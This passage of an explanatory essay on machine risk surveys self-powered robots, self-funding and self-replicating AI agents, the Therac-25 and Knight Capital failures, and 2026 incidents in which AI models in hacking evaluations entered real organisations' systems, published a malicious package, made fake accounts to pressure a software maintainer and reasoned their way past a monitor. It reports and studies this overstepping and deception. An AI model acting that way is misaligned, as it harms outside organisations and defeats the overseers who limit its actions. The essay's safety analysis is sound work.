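But people would have to feed and repair Butler's machines and build new ones. Unless the machines developed something like reproductive organs, they would remain "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". For this reason Butler expected them to treat people kindly, much as people treat their horses and dogs.

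Butler ends the letter, which is partly satire, by urging people to destroy every machine at once. He adds that if they find this impossible, it proves that their servitude has already begun. People therefore have power over a machine that depends on them only if they can do without it.

### A robot that runs on flies

A machine can get its energy from its surroundings without being at all clever. EcoBot-II, a robot from the University of the West of England, got its electricity from food such as dead flies. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, report that it ran for 12 days, moving towards light, measuring the temperature and sending its readings by radio about every 14 minutes. Shepard (2004), in *English University Creates Microbial Fuel Cell Robot*, gives its weight as one kilogram and its speed as 30 centimetres an hour, so it would cover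 less than 90 metres in 12 days.

Its power came from *microbial fuel cells*. In each cell, bacteria break down food in a chamber without oxygen, which releases electrons. Bacteria living in air would pass these electrons to oxygen, but here the electrons go to an electrode and then along a wire to a second electrode. This current runs the robot. Hydrogen ions cross a membrane between the two electrodes and combine at the second one with the electrons and oxygen from the air to form water.

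The food contains plenty of energy, but the bacteria release it slowly and use some of it to live and grow. Electrons also have to reach the surface of an electrode before they can do any work. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* puts the output of biological fuel cells at about 1 milliwatt per square centimetre, compared with 300 to 400 for a common type of hydrogen fuel cell. At 1 milliwatt per square centimetre, one 700-watt data-centre chip would need 70 square metres of fuel cell.

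The EcoBots' fuel cells charged a capacitor, a component that stores electricity, and the robots acted only when its voltage reached a set level. For example, cells supplying 1 milliwatt would deliver 0.84 joules in 14 minutes, enough to run a 400-milliwatt motor for about two seconds. The robot would then have to wait for the capacitor to recharge. *Combination of bioelectrochemical systems and electrochemical capacitors* compares this pattern to the way living things alternate between activity and dormancy.

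*Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2009) defines energetic autonomy as the ability to stay viable for long periods without running fatally short of anything vital. It says that Spirit, NASA's solar-powered Mars rover, already met its definition of an autonomous robot. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, who built EcoBot-II, said that robot had only a "partial form" of energetic autonomy. People still had to feed it, according to the review *Microbial fuel cells*.

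The next model, EcoBot-III, collected food and water, digested the food and expelled the waste. Ieropoulos and colleagues report that it ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure. Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, later designed a soft mouth and an artificial stomach for robots that feed in water. These designs made the robots better at feeding themselves, but not noticeably more intelligent.

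Energy and intelligence may be indirectly connected. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes an experiment in which a simulated robot that had to operate within the energy limits of such a fuel cell evolved simple behaviour that anticipated what it would sense next. The need to find energy can therefore favour cleverer behaviour, as it presumably did in animals. But the ability came from the evolutionary search, and a robot with a fixed program would get only electricity from the same fuel cell.

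Unlike EcoBot-III, the largest AI models are highly capable but cannot supply themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion weights. Models of that size must run in data centres, which makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down.

### An agent that pays its own bills

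Software is self-powered if it pays its own running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that would do paid work online and spend the money on its language model and server. When it had saved enough, it would start a copy of itself on another server. It would also change its methods when they stopped bringing in money.

The agent keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the funds, so the agent does not need a bank to accept it as a customer.

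Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At Level 1, a person supplies everything and can stop the agent by ending the program. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but depends on one hosting company, which can still shut it down no matter how much money the agent has. At Level 3, copies run in several places, so shutting one down does not stop the others. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code when conditions change.

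To reach Level 2, the agent has to break even:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + server + transaction fees + failed attempts

In an invented example, an agent designs 20 posters a day and sells half of them for $5 each. Each poster costs $1.50 in model use, whether or not it sells.

| Per day | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income from 10 posters | $50 |
| Model use for the posters it sells | −$15 |
| Other software tools | −$5 |
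| Server | −$6 |
| Transaction fees | −$3 |
| Model use for the posters it cannot sell | −$15 |
| Surplus | $6 |

If customers buy eight posters a day instead of ten, income falls to $40 while costs stay at $44, and the agent loses $4 a day. It must sell at least nine a day to cover its costs. The agent could also lose its surplus if a website closes its account under the site's rules. If this happens once every 60 days on average, with $400 of unpaid earnings in the account each time, the expected loss is $6.67 a day.

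An agent that breaks even on average can still fail. A bad month may empty its wallet, and once it cannot pay for its server, nobody is there to restart it. This is the financial equivalent of the fatal energy shortage that Ieropoulos and colleagues want robots to avoid.

Real profit margins may be thin too. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a cost of roughly a dollar an hour for running agents on one inexpensive model, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. At that rate, the blogging agent would have had about $32 left for everything else. However, the two figures come from different systems, and the agent might not earn as much in other weeks.

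Some benchmarks suggest that agents can already earn more than they cost on a range of tasks. Qu and colleagues do not think this proves an agent could support itself, because most benchmarks test one task at a time. An agent in the real economy would have to find customers and keep working for months as prices and rules changed. Websites may require proof of identity or ban it for being a machine. People may trick it into sending them money. When it revises its methods, it may overreact to a few recent results and abandon one that worked.

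Copying helps an agent survive only if it starts copies faster than people shut them down. Suppose there are 100 copies, and in a typical week every ten copies start two more while hosting companies shut down three. After one week there are 90, after two weeks 81, and the group gradually dies out. If the two rates were reversed, it would grow by 10% a week. The copies might also compete for the same customers, so twice as many copies would not necessarily earn twice as much.

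Existing examples are limited. Truth Terminal, an early example, is a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues say that most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of new joke cryptocurrencies, which makes them vulnerable when a platform changes its rules.

One objection is that hosting companies and governments will prevent such agents from operating. Qu and colleagues answer that central control affects "prevalence, not existence", since an agent can move to a different company or country. This is reasonable, but having to keep moving raises an agent's costs, so measures that fail to stop it directly could still make it lose money.

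Another objection is that developers have little reason to build something they cannot control. Qu and colleagues reply that independence from any one platform makes an agent's income more reliable, and that some people would release such an agent as an experiment. They also expect the first agents to share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. A developer who controls a shared wallet can stop the agents by emptying it, so the most profitable early designs may also be among the easier ones to stop.

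### What agents could do in 2025

An agent could also run on a model of its own, which it would have to copy to each new machine. In December 2024 a group at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that this was already possible. Two fairly weak models had made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of attempts. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* points out gaps in the statistics and calls for more tightly controlled experiments. In the Fudan tests, the models only had to make a running copy on a separate file system and did not have to pay for a server or keep the copy running.

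The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a wider range of abilities in 2025. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, set models 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four abilities:

- obtaining a copy of the model's weights
- getting the model to run on new computers
- obtaining money or computing
- keeping the copies running for a long time

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 on their hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time would pass about half of such tests. This scoring is a reasonable way to find out whether a model has an ability at all, but an agent that usually fails might run out of money or attract attention before its tenth attempt.

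According to AISI's *RepliBench* post, the models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable server or making a cryptocurrency payment. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI expected later models to do much better at the identity check.

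Black and colleagues concluded that the models of that time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. A model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but even a model that can do each task separately may fail to combine them. AISI also found that models sometimes refused a task after noticing that it was a simulation, or said they had finished when they had done nothing, so a low score did not always mean a lack of ability.

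### Copies on the move in 2026

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in an experiment published in May 2026. Agents moved through a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers and installed working copies of a model. In some tests, the copy then continued the process. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

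Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish, who thinks that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Other experts told Live Science that this was premature. The researchers had instructed the agents to replicate, supplied the tools and chosen easy targets. Moving the model's weights, about 119 gigabytes, through a well-monitored network would also be conspicuous. One expert described the result as "a worm with a planner attached", a *worm* being a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help.

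Some agents have much less to copy. *Personality self-replicators* observes that an agent built with software such as OpenClaw is defined by about 50 kilobytes of text files, less than a two-millionth of the size of Palisade's model. These files contain the agent's instructions and notes, while a model that somebody else runs does the thinking. Such an agent would be easy to copy, but it would still need a company willing to sell it access to a model.

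Anthropic considered a model that doesn't need a data centre or a seller of computing. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned on 12 October that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Anyone can download these models, so no company controls where they run. Device owners would supply the electricity and computing without knowing it.

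To test whether such hardware was powerful enough, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 1,000 words an hour.

In a separate experiment on spreading, GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached every device on a simulated network of eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. This is expected in a long sequence, where a modest gain in reliability at each step can make a large difference to the final result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes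 the task 90% of the time.

Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Later copies also did better when earlier ones left them notes. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. As in the ARC games, the system improved because its text changed, although its weights stayed the same.

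Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound, according to Saxton, and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 on schedule, it will have done so only in this simplified test.

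Kurtzer's criticism is strong against the claim that models can already spread this way outside the laboratory, but Anthropic did not make that claim, and the criticism is weaker against the forecast. The experiment tested whether a model could do the copying once it had access, and many cheap devices are badly secured. It did not test whether a model would try to spread without being told to. However, a criminal could tell it to, and the model's inclinations would then matter much less.

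Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days and there were enough vulnerable devices, it would spread from one device to a million in about two months. To reduce the number of copies, people would have to remove it from more than a fifth of the infected devices every day and keep it from coming back. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic wants people to secure their devices but also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

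### Stopping a machine by withdrawing its support

In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Ordinary worms have used other people's computers and electricity since the 1980s, and many of them were fixed programs. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI worm could also work out how to use a device it had never encountered. Obtaining resources does not make a program more intelligent, although intelligence can help it obtain them. An agent with enough money could rent a better model, but the improvement would come from the company that trained that model.

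Self-supply has a much larger effect on how people can stop a system:

| System | Source of support | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar calculator | Light | Cover it |
| EcoBot-III | Sludge | Pick it up |
| Largest AI models | The developer's data centres | The developer shuts them down |
| Self-funded agent on one server | Its customers | The hosting company closes its account |
| Self-copying small model | Devices whose owners are unaware of it | Owners clean and secure every device |

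EcoBot-III finds its own food but is easy to stop because it is slow and in one place. The self-copying model is hard to stop mainly because it is in many places, each with its own supply. People lose control of a machine that supplies itself only when they have no other practical way to intervene. That could happen with a self-copying model that is no cleverer than people, if removing every copy were impractical.

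According to AISI, the harm from a self-sustaining agent could range from that of an especially persistent spam program to that of costly cyberattacks. Qu and colleagues add that an agent looking for steady income may discover that illegal work pays better than legal work, even if its developer never intended it to break the law. Such an agent would be more dangerous than one that a person had to keep paying for, because its crimes would fund its operation.

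A program that makes a profit remains under people's control as long as they control its money and the computers it runs on. A chatbot whose subscriptions cover its running costs meets the break-even condition, but the company receives the money and can still shut the chatbot down. Butler's warning applies even when people control both the money and the computers. A company can switch off a model in its data centre at any time, but if hospitals, banks and the company's own income depend on that model, the company will have strong reasons not to.

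## Harm done by fixed programs and by general agents

Hospitals and stock exchanges relied on software long before it could write a letter or plan a task, and some of that software did great harm. In two well-documented cases, the software was a fixed program. These cases show that a machine can be dangerous without being intelligent or able to learn.

### The Therac-25 and Knight Capital

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its failures in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat a patient with a beam of electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. Parts of the software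 missed the correction during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, and the machine fired the strong beam with the target out of the way.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six people massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. In one case, the patient received roughly 100 times a normal dose in less than a second. The screen showed an unexplained error number and a dose that was too low, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again.

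The hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault, but fixing it was not enough, because a different error caused the last accident. A counter went back to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. In February 1987 regulators in the United States and Canada told hospitals to stop routine use of the machine until AECL had corrected it. The corrections included hardware that could shut off the beam whatever the software did. The older Therac-20 had the same software error as the machine in Tyler, but it already had hardware protection of this kind, so the error only blew fuses.

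Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, a technician installed new trading software on seven of the company's eight servers and missed the last one. On 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new software reached the eighth server and activated a function that Knight had not used since 2003. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected it from the code that counted the shares, so it kept buying and selling.

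While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and soon needed investors to rescue it. Its staff tried to fix the problem while the trading continued, but they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to malfunction like the eighth. The trading ended only when they shut the system down.

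Neither program had changed its own rules. In Tyler, the operator had learned to type fast enough to trigger the error. Both cases fit Wiener's warning that a machine may finish its work before people can react, which a machine can do without being clever.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 several general-purpose models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises where the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. AISI, the British institute that built RepliBench, had deliberately allowed internet access in its own test.

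| Test and model | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another package |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the systems of a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and took data | The model did not stop in any run after recognising that the company was real |
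| Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | Submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it | The maintainer refused the code |

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

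The known damage was small compared with that of the two fixed programs. The malicious package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 machines, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The Opus 4.7 runs reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026) reports no real-world harm from AISI's own test. The outcome of the most serious attempt in that test depended on one person's judgement (Out-Law, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*).

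Unlike the fixed programs, the models looked for a way around whatever blocked them. The Therac-20 did not try to get around its fuses, but most of the 1,881 actions Mythos 5 took in Anthropic's test went into getting past obstacles. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for the number, failed, and then found an email provider that did not ask for one, all without anyone having programmed these steps.

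### Frozen weights and a changing context

All of these runs were evaluations, not training, so the models' weights were frozen, and by that measure the models were as fixed as the Therac-25's software. But their contexts changed as they carried forward a growing record of their own work. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic's researchers went back to many points in Mythos 5's run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose back to about 40% after the software replaced the long record of the run with a summary for the second time. The same weights produced all these answers, so the differences came from the text the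 model was given.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. If picking things up from context counts as learning, the model learned the wrong thing, since its answers became less accurate as evidence accumulated.

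### What happened when researchers replayed the runs

In a replay, researchers edit the text that the model sees and resume a saved run from a chosen point to check whether a particular piece of information would have changed the outcome. Another model simulates the outside world's responses, so nothing real is at risk.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to treat their surroundings as simulated. It changed its view after the replays. Adding signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which the model noted that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever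 way lets it continue the task.

The internal research model looks less cautious in the replays than in the original run. When the researchers resumed the run from near the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. But when the instructions offered an approved way to give up, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. Part of the danger therefore came from giving the model an exercise it could neither complete nor leave.

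*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own replays. AISI added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that an attack was out of bounds and would do harm. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

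The position of the information may explain why this differs from one of Anthropic's findings. A single line stating that a host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic put that line in the latest result, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary, after which the model could continue for up to 50 turns. Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

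Both investigations rely on the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, neither of which is a reliable record of what produced the behaviour. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's stated confidence was not genuine. Replays are also a problem because the surroundings in them are simulated, so a model that says so is correct.

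The cause in training is also unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Anthropic, which can see the training data, found mild forms of biased reasoning in that data but no increase as training went on. It could not identify a root cause.

### Whether more capable models do more harm

AISI also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios like the one in its incident and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

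| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rises with capability, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues offer a partial explanation. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the main reason stated in their reasoning was that the attack would not work, and more capable models face fewer such obstacles. For the newer models, the reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

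Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, although they are newer and at least as capable, so inclination matters as well as capability. It is hard to say how much the inclination has improved, because the newer models' outputs more often mentioned that they might be in a test of their conduct, and they may behave better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate is also uncertain, because its outputs in 89% of runs included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

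A system's capability can also weaken the checks on it. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The Therac-25 also misled its operator, by displaying a false dose, but it could not produce an argument for continuing.

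Other safeguards would probably have worked. Anthropic's public models have filters that would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth, but the testers had switched these filters off to measure the models' full ability. Like the Therac-25, the exercises lacked an independent barrier.

### When machines could replace the people who stop them

In all these cases, someone or something outside the program could still stop it. The best-known arguments about AI risk are about machines that no one and nothing else could stop.

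Bostrom's condition for a profound issue is that machines could substitute for people across the board, which calculators and chess programs cannot do. Narrow machines can still cause harm, as the Therac-25 did. But the Therac-25 could only take over tasks such as setting a dial, which left people to trace the fault, add the hardware and intervene as officials. A machine that met Bostrom's condition could do all of those jobs. Society might then have few people left who knew how to do them, and the machine might do them better than anyone who tried to stop it.

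The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set more specific conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system is a concern if it has three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans on the basis of a model of the world.
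- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world represents accurately enough what it could gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

These conditions are easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a system need not be good at everything. Money, computing and continued operation help with nearly any goal, so a system with all three properties might pursue them even if nobody had asked it to. Carlsmith then listed what else would have to happen by 2070 for this to end in catastrophe, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had occurred:

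| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

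Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Only the first step is about what the machines can do, while the rest depend largely on how people build and use them, what the machines pursue and whether anyone manages to correct them.

Neither fixed program comes near these conditions. Mythos 5 comes closer, because it is a strong hacker and carried a plan through many setbacks. It looked for money only as a means to something else, which is a small example of the reasoning Carlsmith describes, but it sought enough to pay for a phone number, not lasting control over anything. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The AISI run was worse in one respect, because the model deceived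 people with fake accounts.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the danger from a system acting on its own depends on how its capability combines with autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards, not on capability alone. It also calls for separate evidence for each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe. By that standard, the 2026 incidents provide evidence about the early steps, in which a system acts outside its limits and a safeguard fails, but very little about whether people could lose the ability to recover.

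### Better minds or better equipment

Some critics think the word "superintelligence" misdescribes the whole problem. They argue that the features cited as evidence of a superior mind, such as speed, memory, tirelessness and the ability to run many copies, are better equipment for the kind of thinking that people already do. A calculator's speed, for example, does not make it a higher form of mind.

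The critics add that any real solution can be explained to a person who has enough time and background, so no kind of thinking is possible only for machines. Self-improvement would make a system better at the same mental operations without adding new ones. The critics still expect familiar faults, such as badly set or conflicting goals, to do more damage because the systems are fast, widespread and in charge of important things. People could study such faults and engineer against them, which would be hopeless against a mind beyond all understanding.

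Knight Capital fits this account well, and the 2026 incidents fit it to some extent. Talking oneself into a convenient conclusion is a familiar human failing, and Anthropic regards what it found as a more severe form of problems it had already seen in its models.

A difference in degree can still decide who is in control, so "the same kind of thinking" is weak support for calling AI "a powerful tool". Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, that their case depends on what AIs will be able to do, not on whether they are "really" intelligent. They add that human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. If that is a difference of equipment, it was enough to let one species build rockets and cities and leave the other with no say.

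The argument about explanation has a similar gap. People may be able to understand any machine's plan eventually, but Knight's staff did not have that much time. A system with ordinary mental operations also need not behave like a crane. A crane stops when it meets an obstacle, while Mythos 5 looked for another email provider. The critics are probably right that a system can be dangerous without being incomprehensible. That makes the risk easier to study, but it also means that dangerous systems could arrive sooner than one would expect if they had to be incomprehensible.

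### The cases side by side

The harmful cases are easier to interpret next to some machines that did no harm:

| Case | Breadth | Fixed or learning | Agent | Self-powered | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Narrow | Fixed | No | Solar models, nearly | None |
| EcoBot-III | Narrow | Fixed | Barely | Partly | None |
| AlphaGo Zero in training | Narrow | Learning | Only within Go | No | None |
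| Therac-25 | Narrow | Fixed | No | No | Six overdoses, at least three deaths |
| Knight Capital's software | Narrow | Fixed | Barely | No | Over $460 million |
| Claude models in Anthropic's tests | General | Frozen weights, changing context | Yes | No | Real systems entered, data taken |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | General | Frozen weights, changing context | Yes | No | None known |

These few cases are enough to show that a machine can kill people without being general, learning or supplying itself. They also show that fast learning is not always dangerous, since AlphaGo Zero learned very fast and threatened nobody. The machines that did harm all had access to something that mattered, whether a radiation beam, a stock market or other people's computers, without adequate safeguards. This is nearly true by definition, but access and safeguards are also what the regulators and engineers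 fixed.

The table does not show how likely harm is, because most of its rows were included because something went wrong, and it leaves out the many patients whom the Therac-25 treated safely. Some totals are known for the AI incidents. Anthropic first found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 among 122 attempts, or about one in 12, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to Mythos 5, which made 43 of the attempts. The two rates are not comparable, because the exercises were different and many of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, in which the safeguards are on and nobody tells the model to attack anything.

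The table also cannot show whether breadth or freedom to act matters more, because every general system in it is an agent. It contains no general system that covers its own costs, and none that people were unable to stop, so it does not test Bostrom's or Carlsmith's argument. To separate breadth from freedom to act, researchers would have to give one general model the same job with and without the power to carry out its plans, and count the runs in which nothing happened as carefully as the others.

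## Where laws, surveys and forecasts draw the line

Legislators have to specify which machines a law covers, so they cannot wait for experiments that separate a system's breadth from its freedom to act. Forecasters have to specify the event they expect, because a date means little without one. Both have had to define loose words such as "AI" and "superintelligence" by conditions that somebody can check.

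### What counts as AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers only machines that meet its definition of an "AI system". Such a system has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that its behaviour may change through learning during use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. A language model with frozen weights can therefore be an AI system even if it never learns from its users.

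A calculator seems to pass the Commission's test of autonomy. The Commission says a system has some independence if it takes input from a person and produces an output that nobody specified exactly, and a calculator does this with every sum.

The calculator does not meet the inference requirement. The Commission excludes "basic data processing", in which a system follows fixed rules that people wrote and does no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Its examples include ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and software that averages survey answers. It does not mention calculators, but they clearly belong in this group.

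The words "at any stage" include the time when a developer is building the system. Under European law, a spam filter that learned from labelled emails and then never changed is an AI system, because it got its rules from data. Chollet also looks at how a machine got its skill, but concludes that the intelligence belongs to the process that made the machine and not to the finished product.

The Commission's exclusion of chess software is harder to justify. One of its examples is a chess program that uses *minimax*, the same method of looking ahead that Samuel used in his checkers program. Such a program doesn't need to learn from data if people write its scoring formula. Samuel's program learned the weights in its formula, so it would be more likely to count as AI than many stronger programs written decades later.

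Yet the Commission includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules that people wrote after consulting doctors. It also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI, and minimax is a search method. It is hard to find a principle that includes programs using doctors' rules but excludes programs using chess players' rules. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, criticised the guidelines when the Commission first published them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

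The Commission excludes some systems for reasons other than their method. A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average may use machine learning, but the Commission leaves it out because its performance is so basic. The Commission also suggests that many years of established use may indicate that software for speeding up mathematical optimisation only does basic data processing. This comes close to writing the AI effect into law, since a method can stop counting as AI once people are used to it.

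The Therac-25's software would probably fall outside the definition too, because it followed fixed rules. Patients could still be protected, since the EU regulates medical devices separately. The law also doesn't treat every system that meets the definition as dangerous. The Act imposes obligations mainly according to what people use a system for, and the European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems are subject to none.

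### Calculators in Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in 2024, set rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a place to live. The 2024 text listed technologies that are not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and firewalls.

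But a calculator loses this exclusion if, once deployed, it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A system must meet that same condition to count as high-risk, so the exclusion removes almost nothing and mainly reassures people who use ordinary software.

The exception does make sense as a statement about danger. Suppose a landlord rejects every applicant whose rent would exceed 30% of their income, using a calculator to work out the percentage. The decision matters a great deal to the applicants, and the calculation is a factor in it, although the calculator is no more intelligent than any other. (A lawyer would still object that Colorado's text also required an AI system, and that a calculator isn't one because it doesn't infer anything.) In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, before any of it had taken effect, so the 2024 wording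 is better evidence of how legislators thought about the problem than of a company's duties today.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The European and Colorado laws apply to systems that people already use. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most areas of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power.

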